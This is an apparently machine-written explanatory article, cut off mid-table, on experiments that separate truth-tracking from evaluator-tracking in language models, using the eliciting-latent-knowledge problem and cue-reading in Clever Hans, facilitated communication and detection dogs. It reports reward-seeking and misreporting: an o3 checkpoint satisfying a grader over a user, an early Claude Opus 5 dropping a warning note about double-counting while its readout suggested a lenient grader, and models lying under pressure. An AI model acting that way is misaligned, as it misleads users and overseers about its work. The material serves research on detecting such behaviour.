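# Experimental designs for telling whether a model's answers follow the truth or its evaluator's judgment

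## Why correct answers do not show what a model is tracking

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it first on a very large body of existing writing, then on judgments of its own answers. The person or program that makes those judgments is the *evaluator*. This later training rewards answers the evaluator accepts, so it rewards true answers only as reliably as the evaluator recognizes them. A model can therefore do well either by reporting the facts or by predicting what the evaluator will accept. When the evaluator is right, both approaches produce the same answers and the same score, so a high score is no evidence for one over the other.

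Researchers have designed experiments to tell whether a model's answers follow the truth or its evaluator's judgment. Several are based on methods from animal psychology, where researchers needed to know whether an animal was solving a problem or responding to cues from its questioner.

### How models learn from evaluators

Most of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some scores come from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, which normally means picking the better of two answers. In mathematics and programming, scores can instead come from an answer key, which is either a known solution or a set of tests that the code must pass.

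Plenty of useful work has no key. For medical, legal and financial questions, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight $w_j$ that is negative for faults. A second language model, the *grader*, decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($v_j = 1$) or fails it ($v_j = 0$), and the reward is

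$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The truth of the answer affects this formula only through the grader's verdicts. Plesner and colleagues call a verifier that always returns the right verdict an "oracle" and describe it as unattainable. Human annotators and models approximate it.

Developers also have little reason to pay for the closest approximation. In these experiments, Gemma 4 26B agreed imperfectly with the three leading models that served as reference judges, with an F1 score of 0.76 on the hard medical questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet it was among the best graders to train with, and it cost an estimated $0.45 per thousand medical tasks, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. However, the same judges scored the finished models, so "best" here means scored highest by those judges, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that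 they cannot rule out biases the judges share.

### Two policies, one score

A *policy* is a rule that leads from a question to an answer. Two examples are "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will judge true". $Y$ is the true answer, $E$ is the evaluator's best guess and $D$ is the model's answer. The best an evaluator can do is reward the answer it believes, so the reward is 1 when $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem this way.

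If the evaluator's judgment $E$ matches the truth $Y$ on every training question, a model that always answers $Y$ and a model that always answers $E$ both score 100%. If the evaluator errs on 2% of the questions, the truthful model scores 98%, while a model that can predict the errors still scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from learnable ones. When a rater occasionally presses the wrong button, a model can't exploit the mistake and does best by answering truthfully, but it learns to repeat a plausible kind of error that the rater reliably accepts.

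One example is code review. An engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. The training set includes only code the engineer can judge, so every label is right. Later, the model is given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

| Code | Truth | Engineer's label | Answer under "say what is true" | Answer under "say what the engineer will judge true" |
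|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Subtle bug | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct |

Sound code and obvious bugs make *concordant trials*, in which the truth and the evaluator's belief favour the same answer. The subtle bug makes a *conflict trial*, in which they favour different ones. Training contained no conflict trials, and another million snippets of the kinds it did contain would fit both policies just as well. Friedl and colleagues call the model that follows the engineer an "evaluation simulator". They prove that no training method can exclude it with certainty if the method uses only behaviour and does not favour any among equally capable models. The proof leaves open how often real training produces one, and finding out takes an experiment because the score cannot distinguish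 the two policies.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard illustration. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out about the world that people cannot see for themselves. The report was the first full statement of the problem for AI, but Christiano had mentioned it earlier that year in the post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The post contrasted an "intended policy" of answering honestly with an "instrumental policy" of gaming the training objective, for instance by predicting what a human would say.

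In the report, an imaginary security system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its AI contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose footage looks good to them. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine.

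The predictor must have registered the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted the footage. So Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a component that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They imagine training it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. Two quite different reporters would pass:

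- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks through the points for the diamond and reports "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

The translator answers with what the human should believe, while the simulator answers with what the human would believe. On the easy cases these answers are the same, so both have the same training loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. If a person mislabels a case, the simulator copies the mistake and fits the data better than the translator does.

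*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives one reason to expect training to produce honest reporting and one reason to expect it to produce a simulation of people's answers. Honest reporting may be natural to learn because the model already represents the facts. But a model whose task requires predicting people can already simulate them, and may have to learn from scratch how to translate its representation of the facts into answers.

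The Alignment Research Center, the group behind the report, later held a contest for training methods that would produce the translator, and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes two worlds with identical camera footage. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. When asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while the translator answers "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second.

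A model is *truth-tracking* if its answer changes when the fact changes and the evaluator's expected judgment stays the same. It is *evaluator-tracking* if its answer changes when the evaluator's expected judgment changes and the fact stays the same. The human simulator is an evaluator-tracker, but the term also covers models that track non-human evaluators. Variation alone does not make answers truth-tracking. Some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more from world to world. The Center replied that a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any world consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without tracking what happened to the diamond.

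Evaluator-tracking also does not imply a wish to please. A forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, argues that the human simulator need not care how it looks. It may make people's mistakes because it reasons as they do, which is easier to learn than translating from the predictor. Such a model would repeat the engineer's error about the subtle bug, but it would not necessarily change its answer on learning that this engineer holds an odd opinion. An answer that changes with the evaluator's opinion is therefore stronger evidence of evaluator-tracking than an error the model and evaluator share.

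### False answers and dishonest answers

A model that passes the buggy code may not know that the code has a bug. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most probable given what it has observed. They illustrate the difference with a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report an offside and he goes along with them, his call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks somebody has bribed them and overrules a correct report. His call is also honest, but it is false because he is wrong about his linesmen.

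The model's verdict on the subtle bug could reflect ignorance, either because the snippet contains too little information or because the model lacks the skill to use it. To distinguish ignorance from evaluator-tracking, an experimenter needs evidence of what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

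One way to get such evidence is to ask about the same fact under different conditions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first gives a model a reason to state something false about a known fact. It then asks about that fact three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect checks if the question has only two possible answers, and treats a consistent reply as the model's belief. Accuracy is measured by comparing the belief with the fact, and honesty by comparing the original statement with the belief. Among ten prominent models of the time, the share of lies ranged from about 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

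Those models date from early 2025, but higher accuracy still does not guarantee higher reliability. On a test of factual recall, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and its rate of false answers was 6% higher. Opus 5 also declined to answer less often. More guessing can explain the extra false answers, even if the model is not following an evaluator's judgment.

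The MASK benchmark detects answers that shift under pressure, but it misses a model that always follows its evaluator's judgment. Even a neutral question has an evaluator, so a model that always says what an ordinary reader would accept will do so when answering it, and MASK will record the reader's belief as the model's own.

### Which evaluator

Evaluators differ in their opinions and in how visible they are to the model. A user is present in the conversation and may state a view. The raters whose preferences shaped the model are absent, so the model has only what it learned about their tastes. An automated grader may score the output without being mentioned in the prompt.

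A model may track one evaluator's judgment and ignore another's. *Sycophancy* is shifting an answer towards what a user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. *Reward-seeking* is acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that the same model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training. In one transcript, which they picked as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training, satisfies the grader instead of the user. An experimenter who varied only the user's opinions could mistake such a model for one that tracks the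 truth.

A model's internal activity may represent a grader even when its text never mentions one. Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 5 an expense audit whose prompt did not mention grading. The model noticed that two rules applied to one receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice, and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would add a note about the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions returned "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. A reader of the visible text would have had no reason to suspect that the thought of a grader caused the omission, though the readout does not prove that it did.

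An evaluator-tracker follows the judgment it *expects*, and that expectation can be wrong. A model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and still guess wrong about what the tester wants. In OpenAI's example, a safety test rewards refusing dangerous instructions, but a model may recognize that it is being tested and conclude that the test rewards obedience.

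### Three families of design

Animal psychologists faced the same ambiguity with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was relying on unconscious signals from his owner. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) urges AI researchers to rule out such alternative explanations, as animal psychologists routinely do. Designs for telling whether a model follows the truth or its evaluator's judgment fall into three families.

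A *cue* is anything the subject can perceive that reveals the expected answer without the problem being solved. In a *blinded trial*, the subject can perceive nothing that reveals the evaluator's belief about the answer. If accuracy collapses in such a trial, the subject depended on cues. Blinding is harder with language models than with horses, because a model may have learned in training what evaluators usually think and need no cue during the trial.

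In a conflict trial, as in the subtle bug example, the truth and the evaluator's judgment differ, so the model's answer can match at most one of them. These trials require a *reference answer*, which the experimenter treats as true when scoring. It has to come from a better source than the evaluator under study, or the experimenter will repeat the evaluator's mistakes and mark them as correct.

A *transfer test* uses new kinds of questions, chosen so that a model tracking the truth would answer differently from one tracking its evaluator's judgment. The main alternative explanation for a wrong answer is ignorance, since new questions are often harder. Wrong answers therefore suggest that the model is tracking the evaluator only if they are the ones the evaluator would have accepted and they occur more often than ordinary mistakes can explain.

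Researchers can check any of these tests on a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known property, such as following its evaluator. To examine more than a model's answers, they can also use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations.

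## How cue-reading was detected in animals and in facilitated communication

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. In 1904 he appeared to add, multiply, read, spell, tell the day of the week from a date and name musical notes. Thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched him closely that September and found no tricks. Fraud by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, seemed unlikely because Hans also answered other people while von Osten was away. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments through which Pfungst and the psychologist Carl Stumpf found the explanation. Each experiment tested a possibility that the previous one had left open.

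### Questions to which nobody present knew the answer

A horse that can add should give the right sum whether or not the questioner knows it. Pfungst therefore began with blinded trials, which he called "procedure without knowledge". To test reading, he showed Hans number cards that none of the people present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number.

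For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had both. The men then repeated each sum once they knew the result. Other tasks went the same way:

| Task | Correct, questioner ignorant | Correct, questioner informed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
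| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Earlier testers had occasionally seen Hans fail, but a single failure could be explained by tiredness or by the odd procedure upsetting him. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner did not know the answer with trials in which he did, because a tired horse would not recover on every second trial. In one series, von Osten asked about each card first without seeing it and then after seeing it. Hans tapped 14 and then 8 for the card 8, 8 and then 4 for the card 4, and 9 and then 7 for the card 7.

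In that series, the informed trial always came second, so Hans might have done better because he was getting a second look. The spelling test avoids this problem. Hans spelled by tapping out the row and position of each letter on a board. Pfungst asked him to spell "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans" while knowing the positions of only two of the letters, "a" and "s". Hans got those two right and every other letter wrong. The known and unknown letters came from the same words and the same questioner, so neither repetition nor mood can explain the difference.

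Hans's few correct answers in blinded trials may have been luck. Tapping has no obvious chance rate, because Hans could stop at any number, and he favoured 3, which made up a sixth of all the wrong answers he gave Pfungst. Pfungst therefore gave little weight to a correct 3, which was one of only two successes in ten tests of the horse's memory. When a subject has a favourite answer, the fair test is whether it gives that answer more often when it is correct than when it is wrong.

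The calendar test was flawed because Hans's keeper was standing by. Pfungst and his colleagues named dates and asked Hans for the day of the week. He got 4 of 14 right, and the keeper had known the answer to exactly those four. Those dates were little more than a week away, so the keeper could work them out easily. When the experimenters named more distant dates, neither the keeper nor the horse could answer.

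Most bystanders did not influence Hans's answers. In one test, about twenty spectators knew the answers but Pfungst, who was asking the questions, did not, and Hans solved 2 of 21 problems. Hans responded to people he was used to working with or taking food from. An experimenter can't always tell in advance who those people are, and Pfungst concluded that nobody present should know the answer.

If Hans had passed these tests, von Osten would have been right and the inquiry would have ended. His failure showed that he needed something from the people around him, but it did not indicate what that was.

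### Which sense carried the cue

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him speaking the question silently to himself. When he did something meant to block this sound, such as covering the horse's ears, Hans answered wrongly in 19 of 20 trials. When he left a gap for the sound, Hans was right in all 28. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial and got correct answers even when he took the same steps to block the sound. Hans did equally well when Pfungst had not asked the question at all, aloud or in his head. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, meaning that von Osten expected Hans to fail and unknowingly caused the failure. An experimenter who is also the source of the cue can produce the results his theory predicts, so those results are weak evidence for the theory.

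Pfungst next fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square and stood where the horse could hear but not see him. Then he stepped into view and set the same problem again. Hans strained so hard to see him that some trials remained doubtful, and Pfungst counted those separately. He also kept a separate count for trials with a smaller pair of blinders that von Osten had agreed to earlier.

| Blinders | Questioner unseen | Doubtful | Questioner seen |
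|---|---|---|---|
| Large (102 trials) | 6% correct of 35 | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |
| Small (108 trials) | 24% correct of 25 | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |

Hans wore the large blinders both when he could see the questioner and when he could not, so discomfort does not explain why his accuracy fell from 89% to 6%. The small blinders stuck out from his head at a wide angle and covered only the rear part of his field of vision. In more than a third of the trials with them, nobody could say whether he had looked around the edge. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as blinded. Counted that way, Hans got about 34 of 64 right, or 53%, which would suggest that he could do arithmetic without seeing anyone. A Berlin newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly in blinders, and Pfungst suspected that this was because he could see past them in a similar way.

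Holding a slate in front of the questioner's face did not always block the cues. In repeated trials, Hans answered correctly as long as Pfungst held the slate himself, and never when somebody else held it for him. Pfungst later found that raising a placard at the right moment was enough to make Hans stop tapping. Pfungst's hand probably moved the slate when his head moved, and Hans responded to the slate's movement.

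### Making Hans answer wrongly on purpose

Hans responded to small movements that people didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward a little to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped.

Observers with stopwatches timed whether the questioner's head jerked before the horse reacted. For Pfungst and for Schillings, a traveller who often exhibited the horse, the jerk came first in 74% to 100% of the timed trials, depending on the series. Von Osten's movements were so slight that his figures ranged from 0% to 88%. Timing alone would not have settled the question, so Pfungst also made the movements deliberately.

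When Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the 14th tap, the horse answered 14. When Hans was told to tap 13 and Pfungst stayed bent until 20, the horse tapped 20. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. Hans would also start tapping without being asked a question when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

Unlike the blinders, these trials rule out the possibility that Hans could add but was unwilling to perform without a familiar person in sight. Such a horse would have failed whenever he could not see the questioner, but in these trials he would have stopped at 7.

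Hans was following Pfungst's movements rather than his beliefs, since Pfungst knew that 3 and 4 make 7. In ordinary sessions, Pfungst's movements matched the number he had in mind, so Hans's answers were evaluator-tracking. Asked how many angles a hexagon has, Hans answered 6, then 2, then 27, depending on which number Pfungst was thinking of. Finding out whether an animal understands what a person can see or know would take a different kind of test, such as one using goggles that the animal has learned from its own experience are opaque.

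Hans also had a preferred evaluator. Stumpf and Pfungst stood side by side, each thinking of a different number, and in ten trials Hans always tapped Pfungst's number. When Stumpf thought of 6 and Pfungst thought of nothing, Hans kept tapping until 35, apparently waiting for Pfungst to move. Once Pfungst had walked away, Hans tapped 6 for Stumpf.

Even a careful questioner may be unable to keep still. Pfungst tested this in the laboratory by taking the horse's place. Twenty-five people thought of numbers while he tapped with his hand and watched them for a signal to stop. All but two made the telltale head movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed making it. In related trials, in which people thought of words such as "up" or "no", even people who knew that such movements gave them away found them very hard to suppress. Telling an evaluator to stay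 neutral is therefore much less reliable than keeping the evaluator from knowing the answer.

### When the helper supplies the answer

Hans moved his own hoof, but in facilitated communication a helper, called a facilitator, supports a disabled person's hand or arm while that person types. Its proponents, Biklen and Crossley, held that people with autism show unexpected literacy this way. The typed sentences could be fluent, but readers could not tell from them whether the disabled person or the facilitator had composed them.

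Two controlled studies from 1993, both summarized in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, addressed this by controlling what the helper knew. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues worked with 12 people at an institutional autism programme, chosen because they were its most competent users of the method, and nine helpers. The typists saw pictures of familiar objects and had to type their names. The helper's information varied:

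- *Same information.* Helper and typist saw the same picture. This is a concordant trial, and a correct label could come from either of them.
- *No information.* Only the typist saw a picture. A correct label could come only from the typist.
- *False information.* The helper saw a different picture from the typist's. The label would show whose picture had determined it.

The typists also tried the task alone and could not do it. When the typist and helper saw different pictures, every label that matched either picture matched the helper's. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the helpers were unknowingly determining the words.

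Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues concentrated on the no-information condition, in which helpers could not see or hear the questions. They tested 21 people this way before and after 20 hours of training. During the training, some helpers reported newly discovered abilities in the people they assisted. With the helpers screened, none of the 21 showed unexpected literacy, even after the training.

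Failures are harder to attribute to other causes when the helper is given false information than when the helper is given none. A typist who fails when the helper doesn't know the answer may be nervous, or the helper's support may have become hesitant. Neither explains why the typed word would name a picture that only the helper saw. The results show that this typing was not evidence that the typists had language or something to say, but they don't show that the typists lacked either.

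The mechanism also differs from the horse's, since Hans perceived a cue and acted on it, whereas a typist whose hand is being moved need not perceive anything. In both cases, testing two parties who know different things shows equally well where the information in an answer came from, but not how it got there, which becomes the main difficulty with police dogs.

### A dog's alert or a handler's report

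A detection dog signals a scent by sitting, lying down or freezing, and its handler then announces an alert, so any score measures the dog and handler together. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (2025) notes that a judgment can therefore go wrong at more points than in other forensic work.

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team made two sets of four searches in a church. No area contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. One area was a control. Another had a sheet of paper that the handlers were falsely told marked a scent. A third had hidden food and toys to attract the dog, and the fourth had both the paper and the decoy in the same place. According to Scientific American's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts*, the handlers were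 told beforehand that they might encounter a target scent up to three times in each room.

The teams produced 225 false alerts. According to Erowid's *False Alerts*, only 21 of the 144 searches ended without one. The number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but their locations did. Lit and colleagues, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, report more alerts at locations marked with paper than at those where sausage and tennis balls had drawn the dogs' interest. The handler's belief about a location affected alerts more than the dog's attraction to it.

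The handlers had reason to expect a scent in every room, including the control. The study had no room they believed to be empty, so it doesn't show how many of the 225 alerts would have disappeared if they had expected nothing. The shift towards the paper is better evidence than the total, because the marked and unmarked places can be compared.

The result also doesn't show whether the dog or the handler made the error. A handler who lingers at the red paper may prompt the dog to sit, or the dog may pause there briefly and the handler may take this for an alert. A handler might even report an alert when the dog has done nothing unusual. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) notes that nobody in the earlier study had directly observed the dogs' behaviour.

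They therefore filmed the searches. Twenty professional teams and 39 teams from the sport of scent detection each searched three areas, the last of which was empty. Some handlers knew that there were two targets and that one area had none, while the others did not know how many targets there were. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, and the handlers' knowledge made no detectable difference to these rates. However, sport teams without the information searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer than sport teams with it, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often.

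This is weaker evidence against an effect of belief than it appears. When DeChant and colleagues asked afterwards, the informed and uninformed handlers reported the same expectation of finding something in the last area, so the instructions may not have changed what they believed. Also, nobody had directed them to a particular spot, whereas the red paper directed handlers to one.

The films also showed that when a team missed a target, the dog had still sniffed at it longer than at a comparable place nearby, by about 3 seconds for the sport dogs and 9.5 seconds for the professional ones. The dog had apparently picked up some trace of the scent, but the team's answer did not include it, so a count of alerts would miss it.

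### Keeping the examiner ignorant as well

The usual certification test is single-blind: the examiner knows where the target is, but the handler does not. The examiner can therefore give the location away to the dog, the handler or both. *Double-Blind Assessment*, a definition from NIST, the US standards agency, requires that neither the handler nor the assessor know where the target is, or whether there is one.

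In *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of narcotics tests with 133 teams. In the vehicle search, 94% of teams passed under single-blind conditions and 72% under double-blind conditions. In the luggage search, the pass rates were 100% and 88%, respectively.

We would expect a drop like this if some teams had been reading the examiner's cues, but it doesn't prove that they were. Many teams that failed their first double-blind trial passed on a second attempt. A team that depended entirely on the examiner's cues should have kept failing, so part of the drop probably occurred because the kind of test was unfamiliar.

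DeChant and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions in a smaller comparison of 53 teams. In the condition they called double-blind, the judge knew where the target was but faced a wall, so she could not react to the dog as it approached. The test was not double-blind by the standards agency's definition, because someone in the room knew the answer. The judge was also a researcher who knew about unintended cues, and DeChant and colleagues warn that a less impartial judge might still give such cues.

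Handlers who don't know whether drugs are present may still expect to find them. KUNR (2017) described certification tests in which dice decide whether there are any drugs to find, sometimes with several empty searches in a row. Some new teams failed such a run. The tester, Helfers, thought that the handlers could not believe a car was clean and kept searching it until they saw something that wasn't there. No examiner had given them a false cue, so the expectation was their own, and only searches with nothing to find could reveal it.

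A low score under blinding is also hard to interpret on its own. In *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* (2026), dogs meant to follow one person's scent turned towards the right trail in 28% of single-trail tests and found the person in 15%. The dogs may have scored low because they had lost their handlers' cues or because the trails were hard. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same teams on comparable trails that the handlers knew. Pfungst's trials included this comparison from the start.

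Blinding makes it hard to reward the dog properly, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which alerts are correct. Rewarding every alert encourages false alerts, and rewarding none may make the dog give up. In *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, a study of dogs searching for samples from infected deer, the researcher on site did not know where the samples were. A colleague who did know watched by video call, and the researcher on site signalled success to the dog only after the colleague confirmed that an alert was correct. The handlers also had to say whether they believed each alert, which separates the dog's response from the handler's opinion of it. *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026) used software in place of the informed colleague. The handler faced away from the dog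 until a green or red light came on.

Some cues don't come from people's behaviour. Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, mention dogs trained on small amounts of an explosive that were actually detecting residue from the pipettes used to prepare the samples. Exposing this requires blank samples that have gone through the same pipettes and containers as the real ones, since blinding the handlers and examiners would not have revealed it.

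### Following a person against one's own senses

Hans could not do sums, so he had no correct answer of his own to abandon, but a dog looking for hidden food may well be able to smell where it is. If a person points to the wrong place, the dog has to choose between the smell and the gesture. Lazarowski and colleagues report that dogs often follow human cues that contradict what they can perceive, and that they may follow a gesture over a smell. Trained detection dogs rely on smell more than on sight when they look for targets, so the finding does not reflect a general weakness in dogs' sense of smell.

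This test is informative only if the dog has first shown that it can find the food by smell when nobody points. Otherwise, following the gesture is its best option. If a dog that passes this check then follows the gesture to the empty container, it has deferred to the person despite having the information to choose correctly. Hans's failure in blinded trials, by contrast, showed that he lacked the ability being tested.

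Dogs can sometimes fetch the right object without following a person's cues. Rico, a border collie, seemed to know the names of about 200 objects, mostly toys, and fetched them on request. The horse Hans had also fetched coloured cloths on request, but Pfungst's analysis of his errors shows why a sceptic should suspect cueing. In 73% of 63 errors, Hans brought von Osten the cloth immediately next to the right one. The errors depended on position and showed no pattern by colour. Von Osten was turning his head and body towards the cloth he wanted, and Hans walked in that direction. Hans also did no better at fetching colours than at picking out written words, which ought to have been much harder for a horse that understood the request.

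Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, kept the dog, Rico, from reading cues by having him choose objects where he could not see his owner or the experimenter. The experimenter laid out ten objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another. The owner then asked for two of them, one after the other, and Rico went alone to fetch each. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected by chance.

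The protocol worked because Rico's owner, who knew which object he had asked for, could not signal it while Rico was choosing. It does not establish how Rico understood the words, since he might have learned each one as a command to fetch a particular object. Kaminski and colleagues then tested him with unfamiliar names. The first trial with each name matters most, because he has not yet been rewarded for the right answer.

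### What each design rules out

Rico's result is the only clear pass among these experiments. A pass is easier to interpret than a failure because it shows that the subject didn't need the cue that was removed, whereas interpreting a failure requires looking at which other conditions the experimenter ran.

| Design and result | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hans fails when nobody present knows the answer, and succeeds on alternate trials when the questioner does | Independent problem-solving; fatigue or a bad day | Who gives the cue, and through which sense |
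| Hans fails in large blinders unless he can see the questioner | Sound or smell as a sufficient cue; discomfort from the blinders | A need for a familiar person in view |
| Hans taps 14 for 3 plus 4 when the questioner stays bent | Correct arithmetic that only needs encouragement | Whether he understands anything about the questioner's beliefs |
| The typed word names the picture that only the helper saw | The typist as the source of that word | What the typist could communicate in another way |
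| False alerts gather at a marker that the handler believes in | The dog's sense of smell as the only influence on the reported location | Whether the dog responded or the handler misreported |
| A dog that can find food by smell follows a gesture to an empty container | Inability to find the food | Why the dog defers |
| Rico fetches the named object with nobody in sight | Visual cues from people while he chooses | Whether he treats the word as a name or as a command |

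## Varying the truth and the evaluator's belief separately

Pfungst's deliberate movements and the mismatched pictures in facilitated communication each separated two things that normally occur together. An experimenter can do the same with a language model by choosing claims whose truth varies independently of the evaluator's opinion of them.

### Four rates and two effects

Suppose the model has to affirm or deny a claim. $T$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. $E$ is 1 if the model can expect the evaluator to believe the claim, and 0 if it can expect disbelief. That gives four kinds of trial, and $A(T,E)$ is the rate at which the model affirms claims of each kind. In the code review example, the claim is "this code is correct":

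| | Engineer would pass it ($E=1$) | Engineer would reject it ($E=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is sound** ($T=1$) | Ordinary sound code | Sound code with an odd trick that looks like a bug |
| **Code has a bug** ($T=0$) | Subtle bug | Obvious bug |

The example now includes correct code that looks unusual. A model can catch subtle bugs by rejecting any code that looks unusual, and without this cell it would seem to follow the truth.

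The *truth effect* is the average change in the affirmation rate when a false claim becomes true and the evaluator's expected belief stays the same:

$$\text{truth effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\big(A(1,1)-A(0,1)\big)+\big(A(1,0)-A(0,0)\big)\big]$$

The *evaluator effect* is the average change when the evaluator's expected belief changes and the truth stays the same:

$$\text{evaluator effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\big(A(1,1)-A(1,0)\big)+\big(A(0,1)-A(0,0)\big)\big]$$

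Here are three simple policies and an invented model that falls between them:

| | $A(1,1)$ | $A(0,1)$ | $A(1,0)$ | $A(0,0)$ | Truth effect | Evaluator effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say what the evaluator will believe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Affirm everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented model | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

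The evaluator's belief moves the invented model's answers about twice as much as the truth does, but an ordinary accuracy test would hardly show it. The model is right on 96% of concordant trials and 35% of conflict trials, so if 95% of the trials are concordant, its accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.35$, or about 93%. A model that followed the truth except for random slips on 4% of trials would score 96%, and one that followed the evaluator with the same rate of slips would score 91%.

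The two effects always add up to $A(1,1)-A(0,0)$, which is 0.92 here, so concordant trials determine only their sum. Conflict trials determine how that sum is divided between the two effects, because the evaluator effect minus the truth effect is $A(0,1)-A(1,0)$.

An experimenter therefore needs plenty of conflict trials. With 300 of them, the 95% margin of error on the invented model's 35% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{300}} \approx 0.054,$$

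or about 5 percentage points. If only one question in twenty is a conflict trial, collecting 300 takes 6,000 ordinary questions, while a random sample of 300 questions contains about 15 conflict trials and has a margin of about 24 points. It is much cheaper to construct the conflicts deliberately. The formula also assumes independent trials. Ten rewordings each of 30 questions may be worth little more than 30 trials, for which the margin is 17 points.

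### Matching true and false items

If every conflict trial used a false claim, a model that denied most things would look truthful. The experimenter therefore needs both true and false claims that differ in as little else as possible.

Psychologists who study human reasoning have used this kind of design since the 1980s, with logical validity in place of truth and the believability of the conclusion in place of the evaluator's belief. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, describe the best-known version, by Evans and colleagues. It used the same few terms in all four cells and exchanged their places:

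| Premises | Conclusion | Valid | Believable | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
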